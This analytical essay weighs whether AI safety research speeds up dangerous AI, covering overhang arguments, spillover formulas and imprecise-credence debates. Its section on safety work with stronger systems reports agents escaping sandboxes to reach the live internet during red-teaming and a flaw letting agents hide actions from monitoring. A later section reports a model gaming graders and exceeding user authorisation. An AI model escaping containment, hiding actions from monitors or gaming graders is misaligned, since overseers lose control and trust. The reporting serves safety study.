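| Being too close to the leading companies | 3 |
| Advocating a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting public outreach and policy | 3 |

The interviewer didn't raise every subject with everyone, so the other 12 did not necessarily approve of the three companies' existence. The sample is also skewed, because nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest and most pessimistic safety organisations, was available. People there might have judged the companies more harshly.

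Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something had gone wrong. Adam Gleave thought that the safety community had quite possibly harmed the world, and that one of its big mistakes was creating hype about AI. But he also thought many groups should be less secretive about their research. Jamie Bernardi saw a benefit in the publicity around AI, because ChatGPT had given the public experience of the technology and drawn policymakers' attention to it.

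Richard Ngo objected to how the AI safety movement gains influence. It raises large sums, seeks positions in companies and governments, favours people who share its concerns when hiring and awarding grants, and recruits high-school students. He thought each of these could be justified to some degree, but that together they had made many outsiders deeply distrust the movement. Such distrust could make regulation harder to pass, an effect that counting where graduates work would not measure.

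## What an earlier arrival costs

If safety work brought dangerous AI three weeks closer, the harm depends on what people would have done with those weeks. The condition R > a × c captures this in c, the risk that each lost month adds. People disagree about c even more than about a, and some think c is negative.

One way to estimate c is to ask how much safer the world would be if dangerous AI arrived a year later. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% on the present schedule and 20% with an extra year, c is about 0.4 percentage points per month, the figure used in the earlier examples. Someone who expects governments and companies to waste most of the year might say 24% instead of 20%, which makes c about 0.08. Someone who expects a delay to end in a sudden jump might say 26%, which makes c negative.

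Christiano thought ChatGPT had sped up AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought 8 to 16. The middle of Christiano's range adds about 0.2 points of risk if c is 0.4, and so does the middle of Habryka's if c is 0.08. Two people can therefore disagree fivefold about the weeks and still agree about the harm. Even people who agree about the weeks can disagree about whether there was any harm.

The harm also depends on which weeks the world loses. If a discovery moves the field a week further along an otherwise unchanged path, the world loses a week at today's level of AI and reaches the end of the path a week sooner, but every later stage lasts as long as it would have. In a footnote to his post on RLHF, Christiano argued that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week was not a major harm, partly because so little work on reducing the risk was going on in any week of 2018.

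### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential in existing hardware, methods or models that allows a sudden jump in capabilities once someone exploits it. If safety researchers had avoided RLHF, Christiano argued, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Unspent money can create an overhang too. He would much prefer that the training run for transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. A company already spending $10 billion on a run will struggle to spend ten times as much, while one spending $1 billion might do so within a year or two.

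He thinks the argument applies especially well to simple ideas such as RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting. Anyone can pick these up quickly later, whereas building chip factories and training engineers takes years. He acknowledges that the field might skip the simple version and go straight to a more sophisticated one.

A jump is worse than steady progress if the time just before the danger is the most useful. *Slowing AI*, a forum post on this "crunch time", argues that it is, because researchers will have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of what dangerous systems look like. Governments and companies will also be more attentive, and companies will be able to apply costly safeguards to the systems that need them. Christiano thought in 2023 that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he thought the average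 difference was smaller.

Some considerations favour gaining time early instead. If Soares is right that a new theory of alignment takes a generation of researchers, an extra year at the end would help little. *Slowing AI* notes that the field will be more crowded by then, so each person will have less influence. Extra time may also be harder to get later. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* points out that human-level AI will be extremely valuable, so people will be less willing to stop developing it.

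### Christiano's sum as a formula

In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano called it a really strong bet that faster progress now leads to slower progress later. He was unsure how large this effect is and how much more valuable time is when dangerous AI is close. In his example, a one-year speed-up now makes dangerous AI arrive half a year sooner, and a year close to its arrival is worth twice as much as a year now.

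Let s be the share of the speed-up that lasts until the end, and v the value of a late year compared with a year now. Speeding up AI by one year costs one present year and adds 1 − s late years. The net effect, measured in present years, is

(1 − s)v − 1.

Christiano's figures, s = 0.5 and v = 2, give zero. The table varies both, with losses shown as negative numbers.

| Share that lasts (s) | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 | v = 10 |
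|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 | +6.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.5 | −2 | −3.5 |

To express a result in percentage points, we multiply it by the risk that a year of present-day preparation removes. Christiano's figures also imply a much smaller value for the factor C in his model of spillovers, which counts the whole month as lost.

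The row for s = 1 describes the simple exponential model, in which a speed-up shifts the whole later path by the same amount. The value of late time then makes no difference, because the amount of late time stays the same. In the last row the speed-up grows, as Conjecture's writers expect when a discovery attracts investment that would not otherwise have come. Late time then shrinks as well, so the speed-up looks worst to someone who values late time highly. Whether s is above or below 1 therefore matters more than the exact value of v.

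### When faster progress turned from good to bad

A speed-up does no net harm as long as v is at least 1/(1 − s). But v falls as the danger approaches, because the present is by then late. So any speed-up that lasts even partly must become harmful at some point.

Christiano places that point around GPT-3. He thinks the world would probably be better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010 instead of 2020. The field might then have reached the level of early 2023 in 2018, taking eight years after GPT-3 instead of three. The ten-year head start would have brought that level forward by only five years, which is his factor of one half again. But GPT-3 would have been hard to build in 2010. If the price of computing halves every two years, it would have cost 32 times as much as in 2020, and nobody had yet invented the transformer.

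Conjecture's writers fully agreed that such a turning point existed but thought it was probably GPT-2, or a similar event that made large language models the dominant approach. GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out little more than a year apart, so the disagreement matters mainly for judging OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3. Both sides believed that faster progress was doing harm by 2023.

Christiano was not confident of this. He thought it fairly likely that he would later say he had been wrong, because really good safety work might begin only when researchers had systems that showed the risks. Work done in 2023 would then have mattered so little, compared with work done close to the arrival of dangerous AI, that faster progress in 2023 was beneficial. He added that if catastrophically risky AI was very near, the progress of 2023 could be significantly harmful. Two people using the same formula can therefore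 disagree about whether faster progress in a given year is harmful, if one expects the danger in 2027 and the other in 2040.

### Whether closing an overhang is safe

Conjecture's writers object that nobody can distinguish closing an overhang from discovering a new capability, and that there is no theory of which capabilities are safe in which models. A method that is harmless in GPT-3 might be dangerous in GPT-4, and if people find it early, developers will build it into every later model.

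A commenter on their post gave two conditions under which closing an overhang is obviously good. Somebody must be almost certain to close it eventually, and closing it early must have no further effect on capabilities. Impressive demonstrations can't attract more investment, and having the better systems for longer can't teach anyone how to advance capabilities further. The overhang also can't be the only remaining barrier to AGI. As an extreme case that meets the conditions, the commenter imagined a button that makes half of all the remaining capabilities research happen at once, followed by a halt until the field would have got that far anyway. AGI arrives on the same date, so s is zero in the formula, and people have had much longer to study advanced systems.

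These conditions are stricter than a comparison of costs and benefits requires. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody would have closed the overhang anyway, and a 20% chance that nobody would have, so that the speed-up lasts in full. With s = 0.5 and v = 4, a one-year speed-up then has an expected gain of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 years. With Christiano's v of 2, it has an expected loss of 0.2 years. A little doubt about whether the overhang would have been closed anyway therefore makes his break-even case harmful, but the speed-up can still help if late time is worth much more.

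The condition about investment is harder to meet. ChatGPT closed an overhang by showing people what existing models could do, but it also made Google more willing to spend. Christiano's half-year estimate allows for some extra investment, since he assumes that more impressive AI brings spending, training and product-building forward by less than a year. Nobody has measured whether that assumption holds when a demonstration starts a race.

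Shah, who also believes that overhangs matter, answered that people in the debate claim only that a smaller overhang offsets some of the harm of faster progress, not that faster progress is good in every respect. The commenter then settled on a weaker position, that the benefit of closing an overhang is usually much smaller than the harm from the lost time, but Shah wanted an argument for that too.

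### How much of a delay the field makes up

The overhang argument also implies that a pause delays AI progress by less than the length of the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models. In one, a company that resumes training after a pause quickly catches up with where it would have been, so s is 0. In the other, it continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so s is 1. The post places the truth somewhere in between. Full catch-up is unlikely because a company that pauses also loses revenue, staff, user data, help from better AI tools and the experience of training slightly smaller models first. A jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly, so one is unlikely if regulators raise a limit on training gradually.

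*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, drafted in August 2023, adds that a pause would reduce demand for chips, chip research and new staff, and that many steps in AI development have to happen in sequence. Even if the field did catch up, it would lose valuable time near the end only if it did so within months. Many people who worry about overhangs expect that final period to last only a year or two anyway.

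A critic replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. Three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times as much computing for the same money. Better algorithms would add another factor of 64, and budgets that doubled every year would add a factor of 8. Multiplied together, these could make the first training run after the pause about 32,000 times as large in effect. But the two chips the critic compared came out about two years apart. At that rate the hardware factor is 8, and if algorithms only keep pace with hardware, the total is 512. Without a pause, companies would have made the same increase in steps over the three years. The calculation also assumes that a pause wouldn't slow budgets or chip development, which was the point in dispute.

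Another commenter thought that the answer depends on the kind of pause. If governments stop only the largest training runs, chip development and research on algorithms continue almost as before, and most of the overhang remains. Safety researchers who avoid a useful technique have a similar effect, because they hold back one idea while the rest of the field advances. The overhang argument therefore applies most to restraint that safety researchers can practise by themselves and least to a halt of the whole industry.

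### Safety work on stronger systems

If safety work is worth more when done later, work on the systems of 2026 should have achieved more than work on those of 2023. It clearly has in one area, the security of the environments that restrict AI agents. After a research model got limited internet access in September 2026, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then repaired the flaws the agents had used.

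The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The models of 2023 could hardly have found such flaws, and an extra year of work on them would have taught researchers little about containing agents like these.

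The other evidence is less clear. The August study of automated alignment research needed a strong model to do the research, but it repaired only small models. The survey of safety papers and posts also suggests that researchers could have done most of the published work with weaker systems, though the few exceptions may have been unusually valuable. Nobody has estimated how much the work from either period reduced risk.

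### What a week costs when progress is faster

METR measures how capable AI agents are by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the agents have a 50% chance of completing. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of this horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models. At that rate the horizon grows roughly tenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's old estimate of seven months.

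When agents' time horizons double faster, losing a late week does more harm, but a given spillover loses fewer weeks. Suppose that agents become dangerous somewhere between being able to do a day's work and being able to do a month's. Crossing that range takes a little over four doublings, or about 30 months at the historical rate and 19 months at the 2025 rate. If each doubling of the time available for preparation removes the same amount of risk, a week is worth about one and a half times as much in the shorter period. But a technique that lengthens the time horizon by 10% saves the field 29 days at the historical rate and only 19 days at the 2025 rate. Under these assumptions the two changes cancel exactly, so the technique does the same harm at either rate.

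They no longer cancel if AI systems speed up the research itself. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives more detail on METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI probably explains most of the increase. A safety technique that makes research agents more reliable could then speed up everything that follows, which puts s above 1. A spillover in 2018 took away a quiet week and may have slowed the field later, while one in 2026 could take away a week when time is already short and reduce the time that remains.

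Ramez Naam disputes the pace in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons. From June to October 2026, the length of research task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail, so his figures don't contradict METR's finding for Anthropic. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

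### Whether companies caught up after the 2026 pauses

During its August pause, OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. During that pause, OpenAI still released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, presumably because it had already trained them.

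It also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update to its most advanced model, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's best on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On a broader index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the leading models tied unless Anthropic's ran at its most expensive setting, Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

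So OpenAI stayed near the front, but that is weak evidence that it caught up. At the 2025 doubling time, 11 days of lost progress would shorten a model's time horizon by about 6%, which is too small to detect. Anthropic had also suspended some of its training that summer, so we can't learn much from the gap between the two companies about how much either lost. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run will be a better test, particularly if other companies keep going.

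The time OpenAI spent on Astra may not have improved safety much. The company had scrapped version 6.1 partly because the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. Mowshowitz found version 6.2 highly intelligent but poor at working out what users wanted, prone to exploiting how graders score its work, and "pretty misaligned". Altman said OpenAI still had work to do to make its models pleasant to work with. An extra month late in AI development is more valuable than an early one only if the company that gains it uses it to work on safety.

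### Reasons to want AI sooner

Shah mentioned two further arguments that alignment researchers sometimes give for faster progress. International politics may get worse, so it may be better for AGI to arrive while conditions are still fairly good. AGI might also help solve the world's other problems, including other threats to human survival.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* weighs a similar concern about politics. A later arrival improves the future by giving society more time to handle the other challenges that very rapid AI progress would bring. But it also makes the future worse, because authoritarian countries would be likely to control more of it. Forethought does not think either effect settles the matter for every kind of work.

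One reader of the Conjecture post asked what follows if the world without AGI has a more than 11% chance of catastrophe, given war, social unrest, nuclear proliferation and easier access to biological weapons. The strength of this argument depends on how soon those dangers would strike. An 11% risk spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.02 points a month, roughly a twentieth of the 0.4 points that a month of preparation is worth in the earlier examples. To match 0.4 points a month, the whole 11% would have to fall within the next 27 months or so, and AGI would have to remove all of it. But if an extra month of preparation removes only 0.02 points of AI risk, the two sides are about equal even with the 11% spread over 50 years.

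## Whether uncertainty leaves the sign of safety work open

Some philosophers and members of the effective altruism movement think the evidence may be too thin to show even whether safety work does more good than harm in expectation. People who disagree about by how many weeks safety work has sped up AI, and how much harm each of those weeks does, could still average their estimates and reach a verdict, but on this view the average would mean very little.

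### Uncertain or indeterminate

Holden Karnofsky, who joined OpenAI's board as part of Open Philanthropy's grant, doubts that his own work on AI has even a 51% chance of doing good overall. He expects the figure to move towards 50% as people learn about more side effects. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 post that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, quotes his remarks from a podcast. Karnofsky still thinks AI safety is a great cause to work in.

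A project can be good in expectation even if it is nearly as likely to do harm as good. Suppose it has a 51% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 0.002 points, so someone who goes by expected value should do it unless something better is available.

Suppose nobody can justify choosing 51% over 47% or 54%. Someone with imprecise credences keeps every probability that the evidence allows, perhaps everything from 45% to 55%, and works out the expected effect under each. These effects range from raising the risk by 0.01 points to lowering it by 0.01.

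The usual motivation for imprecise credences is that a single probability can imply more knowledge than anyone has. If an urn holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, you have a good reason to put the chance of drawing black at 50%. If all you know about another urn is that each marble is either black or white, you could say 50% again, but that number wouldn't reflect any knowledge of the proportions. Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, rejects imprecise credences but thinks the best version of the view represents belief as a set of complete probability functions, not as a separate range for each claim. A complete function records how claims depend on each other, which matters for estimating spillovers.

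Maximality is a rule for choosing with such a set. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability function in the set. In the example, neither doing the project nor leaving it alone is better than the other, so the sign of the project is indeterminate.

An indeterminate sign is different from a tie. If the chance of success were exactly 50%, the project would break even, and an extra benefit of 0.001 points would make it worth doing. With a range of 45% to 55%, the same extra benefit only shifts the expected effect to between 0.009 points of harm and 0.011 points of good, and the sign stays indeterminate. Maximality permits either choice in such a case, so an indeterminate sign supports stopping safety research no more than it supports continuing it.

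### The argument from unawareness

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) says he thinks people should sometimes suspend judgment about whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely. He then applied this to anyone trying to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live, with AI safety work as his main example. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the shortest version of the argument.

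He starts from the view that to justify preferring one action to another on these impartial grounds, you need some reason to expect that a perfect reasoner with your evidence, who could add up all the consequences, would assign the preferred action the higher expected value. Without such a reason, he thinks the preference is arbitrary, even if the action looks good or follows a sensible rule of thumb.

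People can't have such a reason if they understand the consequences too coarsely. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers worlds in which everyone dies and worlds in which people live comfortably without power, and the AI might go on to create a great deal of happiness or suffering elsewhere. These worlds differ enormously in value, and nobody can list them all or say how likely each one is. There are also possibilities nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni calls both problems unawareness.

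To compare two actions, he therefore breaks each coarse outcome, including a catch-all for whatever nobody has thought of, into rough examples of what it might contain, and gives each example a value. He uses a set of probability distributions over the examples, because no single way of weighting them is better justified than many others. Each action's expected value differs from one distribution to another, and one action is better only if its expected value is higher under all of them.

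He expects the sets to be wide. The possibilities that people have thought of aren't a fair sample, because they depend on what interests people, what they read and what their community already believes. Nobody knows whether the sample is biased for or against safety work, so the considerations people have missed could be either less or more favorable to it than the known ones.

The remaining step is DiGiovanni's empirical claim that people's understanding of any two real actions is this coarse once they count all the consequences. He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds, including alignment research, donating to fight poverty and doing nothing.

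He doesn't think everyday decisions have the same problem. Someone eating a sandwich knows roughly how food works and has eaten many meals safely, so their probabilities may be imprecise but still settle the choice. Safety researchers have no comparable experience of steering the arrival of superintelligence.

Some people act on conclusions like this. According to *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, Jesse Clifton stepped down in 2025 as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk for similar reasons. Clifton had worked with DiGiovanni on the earlier writing behind the 2025 post.

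### Good destinations and working steering

DiGiovanni distinguishes uncertainty about which outcomes are good from uncertainty about whether an action makes those outcomes more likely. Someone might be sure that AI takeover is worse than the alternatives and still not know whether a given project makes it less likely. Acceleration mainly raises the second problem, because a project meant to prevent takeover may make it more likely by leaving the world less time to prepare.

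He illustrates both with an invented model in which work on AI control changes the probability of each of four possible long-run futures. He gives a range for every quantity and calls his estimates wild guesses. For example, the change in the probability of takeover ranges from a fall of 0.02 to a rise of 0.01. He then picks pairs of cases from these ranges. In the pair below, each future has the same value in both cases, but the effect on takeover differs. The change in the probability of malevolent rule is whatever makes the four changes sum to zero.

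| Future | Value | Change in probability, work lowers takeover | Contribution | Change in probability, work raises takeover | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 0 | −0.005 | 0 | +0.005 | 0 |
| Benevolent people decide | 0.6 | +0.010 | +0.0060 | +0.010 | +0.0060 |
| Malevolent people decide | −0.1 | +0.005 | −0.0005 | +0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Anything else | 0.5 | −0.010 | −0.0050 | −0.020 | −0.0100 |
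| Total | | 0 | +0.0005 | 0 | −0.0045 |

Takeover adds nothing to either total, because this pair gives it a value of zero. The flip comes from the last future, "anything else", which is worth 0.5. In the worse case, the work moves an extra 0.01 of probability from that future to takeover. This lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is the gap between the totals.

Even in the favourable case, the total barely exceeds zero. The work lowers the chance of takeover by half a percentage point, but it also makes malevolent rule more likely and the fairly good "anything else" less likely. If "anything else" were worth 0.6 instead of 0.5, the total would be −0.0005. His range for that value runs from −0.2 to 1.5, so uncertainty about how good each future is can flip the sign even if the work's effect on the probability of each future stays the same.

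The first case turns into the second if acceleration adds a full percentage point to the chance of takeover. If each month of earlier arrival adds 0.4 points of risk, the work would have to bring dangerous AI forward by two and a half months. If each month adds only 0.08 points, it would take about a year. Christiano estimates that even ChatGPT accelerated AI by no more than four weeks. But a project a hundredth of the size of the one in the table would change the probabilities by a hundredth as much, so at 0.4 points a month, less than a day of acceleration would flip the sign. The table shows that a flip is possible within guessed ranges. Whether it is likely depends on the ratio of time lost to risk removed, which people can study.

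Much of the argument's force also comes from the wide range of consequences it considers. Someone who wants only to prevent AI from killing people alive today doesn't need to know how an AI would use distant galaxies, or how its values would compare with a human dictator's. For that person, takeover is plainly bad, and the question is whether safety work makes it less likely. DiGiovanni accepts that narrower aims leave less room for surprises, but he thinks the next few years of AI are so unfamiliar that estimates of anyone's influence on them remain very imprecise.

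### A set of values for spillovers

Christiano's model of spillovers calculates safety research's ratio of harm to benefit by multiplying safety researchers' share of the field, how much they accidentally speed up AI, and the harm from losing a month. In this model, safety research does net good if the ratio is below 1.

Suppose the evidence allows any A from 1% to 10% and any B from 0.1 to 10, and C is 10. The ratio then ranges from 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01 to 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10. This range includes values on both sides of break-even, so under maximality safety research is neither better nor worse than no safety research.

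If B can't exceed 1, the highest ratio is 0.1 × 1 × 10 = 1, so safety research breaks even in that extreme case and does net good in all the others. Strictly, maximality requires an advantage under every assignment, so a single tie blocks a verdict in favor of the research. But nobody who is sure that research can only help or break even would hesitate because of a tie, and any cap on B below 1 removes it.

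| Range of B | C | Ratio of harm to benefit, with A from 1% to 10% | Sign of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 10 | 10 | 0.01 to 10 | Open |
| 0.1 to 1 | 10 | 0.01 to 1 | Never negative |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 10 | 0.01 to 0.5 | Positive |
| 0.1 to 1 | 100 | 0.1 to 10 | Open |

So when C is 10, whether this route alone leaves the sign open depends on the evidence about B. The last row shows that C matters too. If losing a month is now ten times as bad as Christiano assumed in 2023, a good result is guaranteed at an A of 10% only if B is below 0.1.

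A cap of 1 seems reasonable for the field as a whole, since a higher value would mean that safety researchers speed up AI more by accident than they could by trying. The main reason to doubt the cap is that safety work attracts investment, which B would have to include and which nobody has measured.

Spreading probability evenly over the possible values may not settle the question, because the answer can depend on what "evenly" means. Suppose A and B are independent and the research has the same benefit in every case. If all values between the extremes are equally likely, the expected ratio is about 2.8, so safety research does harm on average. If instead B is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10, and A is spread in the same proportional way, the expected ratio is about 0.84, so the research does good on average. Neither spread is obviously the neutral one, which is the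 kind of arbitrariness that worries DiGiovanni. If B is capped at 1, the two ratios fall to 0.30 and 0.15, and the research does good on average under either spread.

The calculation also pairs any value of A with any value of B. But part of the spread in A comes from disagreement about who counts as an AI researcher, and a narrower count raises A and lowers B in the same proportion. If this disagreement explained the whole spread in A, the ratio would run from 0.01 to 1 even with B as high as 10 on the broad count. Using separate ranges for A and B loses this link and makes the sign look more open than it is, but a set of complete probability functions can keep the link.

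### Which probabilities are reasonable

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who argue that people should give great weight to the far future, accept that credences might be imprecise but deny that this makes much difference for AI. They don't think any reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000. If they are right, no function in such a set implies that the work does net harm.

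DiGiovanni thinks this badly understates how easily such work can backfire. The history of the AI companies partly supports him, since a reasonable person can believe that founding them did more harm than all the technical research did good. The claim that "efforts to mitigate AI risk" as a whole do more good than harm is therefore hard to defend. The claim is much stronger for a study of deception in small open models, because nobody has described a way for such a study to speed up dangerous AI by more than a tiny amount.

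Greaves and MacAskill are right, though, that a set of probabilities should exclude assignments that conflict with what people know. If a B of 10 is implausible for the whole field, it doesn't need to stay in the set just because someone once proposed it.

### Defenders of a single best guess

Other critics reject the use of a set of probabilities. Lewis and Shulman, two of those DiGiovanni answers, argue that people make better decisions and predictions when they commit to precise probabilities. Lewis argues that people who forecast wars and elections do better than chance on questions that look hopelessly complicated, so their guesses about which actions help should also be worth something.

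DiGiovanni replies that wars and elections involve familiar human behaviour, and that forecasters find out whether they were right. Nobody has checked a forecast about what happens after superintelligence. Experienced forecasters' estimates of AI risk also differ by factors of hundreds or more, even after long debate, which he would not expect if their intuition could settle the question. These are good reasons to distrust guesses about the far future, but they are less persuasive about whether a training method will speed up next year's models, a question similar to those forecasters get feedback on.

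A simple objection is that people have to choose anyway. Nate Soares argues that a person whose life depends on naming a minute will name the best one they can, even if the precision feels uncomfortable. DiGiovanni agrees that the person must choose, but says that having to choose between A and B is no reason to think A is better.

Imprecise credences can also cost money. Suppose you put the chance of some claim anywhere between 40% and 60%. One bet pays $12 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false, so its expected value runs from −$1.20 to +$3.20. A second bet pays $12 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, so its expected value has the same range. Maximality lets you refuse each bet as it is offered, but taking both would gain you $2 whether or not the claim is true.

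The obvious defence is to judge the bets together, which works if you know that both are coming. A related argument is that people who find options incomparable will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. DiGiovanni answers that this assumes people should make each choice without regard to earlier choices, a principle he finds much less plausible than his own premises. The example of the two bets is still useful to funders, because a foundation that looks at grants one at a time could turn down two that would be clearly good as a pair.

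MacAskill instead replies that the unknown effects cancel out. Any action might do enormous harm in ways nobody can foresee, but it might equally do enormous good, so people can base their decisions on the effects they can estimate. DiGiovanni objects that the cancellation can't be exact. If you learn of a new way safety work might backfire, you should change your view of the risks still undiscovered, and there is no reason for that change to leave the unknown harms and benefits perfectly balanced.

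But defenders of a best guess don't need the unknown effects to cancel out exactly. If a project's known effects lower risk by 0.5 points and the expected value of its unknown effects is between −0.1 and +0.1, the project is good. The sign is open only if that expected value might be below −0.5. The dispute is therefore about how much expected harm to assign to effects that nobody has imagined, which neither side has measured.

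The debate hasn't produced agreement. An essay competition on the argument drew 76 entries in August 2026 (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges gave first prize to Elliott Thornley but withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000 because the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. Two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Clifton, so their decision is weak evidence of how the replies would strike a neutral reader. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists two entries that argue against maximality itself. Someone who rejects that rule needs another way to choose from a set of expected values. Averaging them, or taking the middle, brings back the question of how to weight them.

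### Do past reversals support the argument?

DiGiovanni cites history as evidence that large surprises are still to come. Several efforts that seemed good turned out to have side effects that might outweigh the benefit. One of his examples is early warnings about AI risk, which may have helped to inspire the companies now building dangerous systems. Another is campaigns against eating beef, which may lead people to eat more chicken. Since a cow provides far more meat than a chicken, many more animals may suffer.

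One critic doubted that such cases involve unawareness. Nick Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" by 2011, and in 2015 someone told the critic that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing net harm because of this hazard. The campaigners' problem with chicken was also known for years before most of them thought about it. In each case people had heard of the risk and misjudged its size. The critic also thought that discussions of how to do good had become more precise since 2016 without uncovering many new kinds of consideration, as one would expect if few big surprises remained.

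The record on AI fits the critic's account, because well before ChatGPT succeeded, people were warning that OpenAI and RLHF might do harm.

DiGiovanni replied that people knew of such risks only vaguely, and gave them too little weight because they hadn't worked out how the harm would happen. This is a fair reason to keep B's range wide. But better evidence can reduce errors in judging known risks, whereas the argument from unawareness depends on risks that evidence can't yet reveal. Older history offers better examples of these. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine altruists in the Middle Ages who might have spread Christianity by force because they had no idea what science would later do for people. A commenter gave the example of the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while looking for a way to live for ever. These surprises unfolded over centuries, so they bear more on the far future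 than on whether a paper published this year brings dangerous AI a week closer.

### Adding backfire risks one at a time

Richard Ngo objected that people also lack exact models and miss things when making ordinary decisions, yet nobody considers them clueless in those cases. DiGiovanni thinks there is a principled threshold, crossed when our understanding is so coarse that the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. That leaves the practical problem of working out which real decisions cross it.

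One competition entry suggests finding the threshold by starting with a clear case and making it gradually more realistic, which it presents as a train journey towards a place called Arbitraryland. The first stop is a button that is certain to wipe out humanity, an easy case for anyone who thinks extinction is bad. At the next stop, someone can prevent a hostile superintelligence from attempting the same thing, but there is a small chance that prevention backfires, since people who survived the attempt might be better prepared for later dangers. Later stops include nuclear war, lobbying for a larger non-proliferation budget and, near the end, recruiting people to AI safety. The guide always gets off before the first realistic stop, but admits that she can't say exactly where the border is.

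The same procedure works for a safety project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its intended effect lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

| Risk added | Most it could cost | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.5 to 1.0 points |
| The project brings dangerous AI forward by up to a week | 0.1 points | 0.4 to 1.0 points |
| Its staff would otherwise have done other safety work | 0.3 points | 0.1 to 1.0 points |
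| Companies respond by taking more risk | 60% of the intended reduction | −0.2 to 1.0 points |

In the worst case, the intended reduction is 0.5 points, companies give back 0.3 of them, and the other two harms take away 0.4 more, for a net effect of −0.2. The project is good under every assignment until the last step, but subtracting the harms in a different order would move the change of sign to a different harm. Evidence that companies give back at most a tenth of the reduction would settle the sign, because the net effect would then range from 0.05 to 1.0. A study that halved the estimate of the acceleration in the second row would not settle it, because that harm is the smallest of the three.

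DiGiovanni would add another row for everything nobody has thought of, and say that no one can justify a limit on its size. An optimist would say that researchers have spent a long time looking hard for ways safety work backfires and keep finding the same few mechanisms, and that this is evidence against large hidden ones. Whoever builds such a table has to decide how much weight to give that search.

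### Choosing projects when the sign is open

Some safety projects can be ranked even when it is unclear whether safety work as a whole does more good than harm. Suppose two projects remove the same amount of risk, somewhere between 0.1 and 1 points, but the first brings dangerous AI forward by half a month and the second by two months. Each lost month adds between 0.08 and 0.8 points of risk. The first project is then worth between −0.3 and +0.96 points and the second between −1.5 and +0.84, so neither is certain to beat doing nothing. But the first is better than the second under every assignment of values, by between 0.12 and 1.2 points, because the risk removed and the harm of a lost month are uncertain but the same for both. Maximality therefore ranks the first project above the second.

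This way of ranking projects fails if the earlier arrival of advanced AI might be good, as some people who worry about an overhang believe, or if the projects differ in how much risk they might remove. It also covers only known side effects. DiGiovanni would say that each project has unknown effects of its own, which could reverse the ranking.

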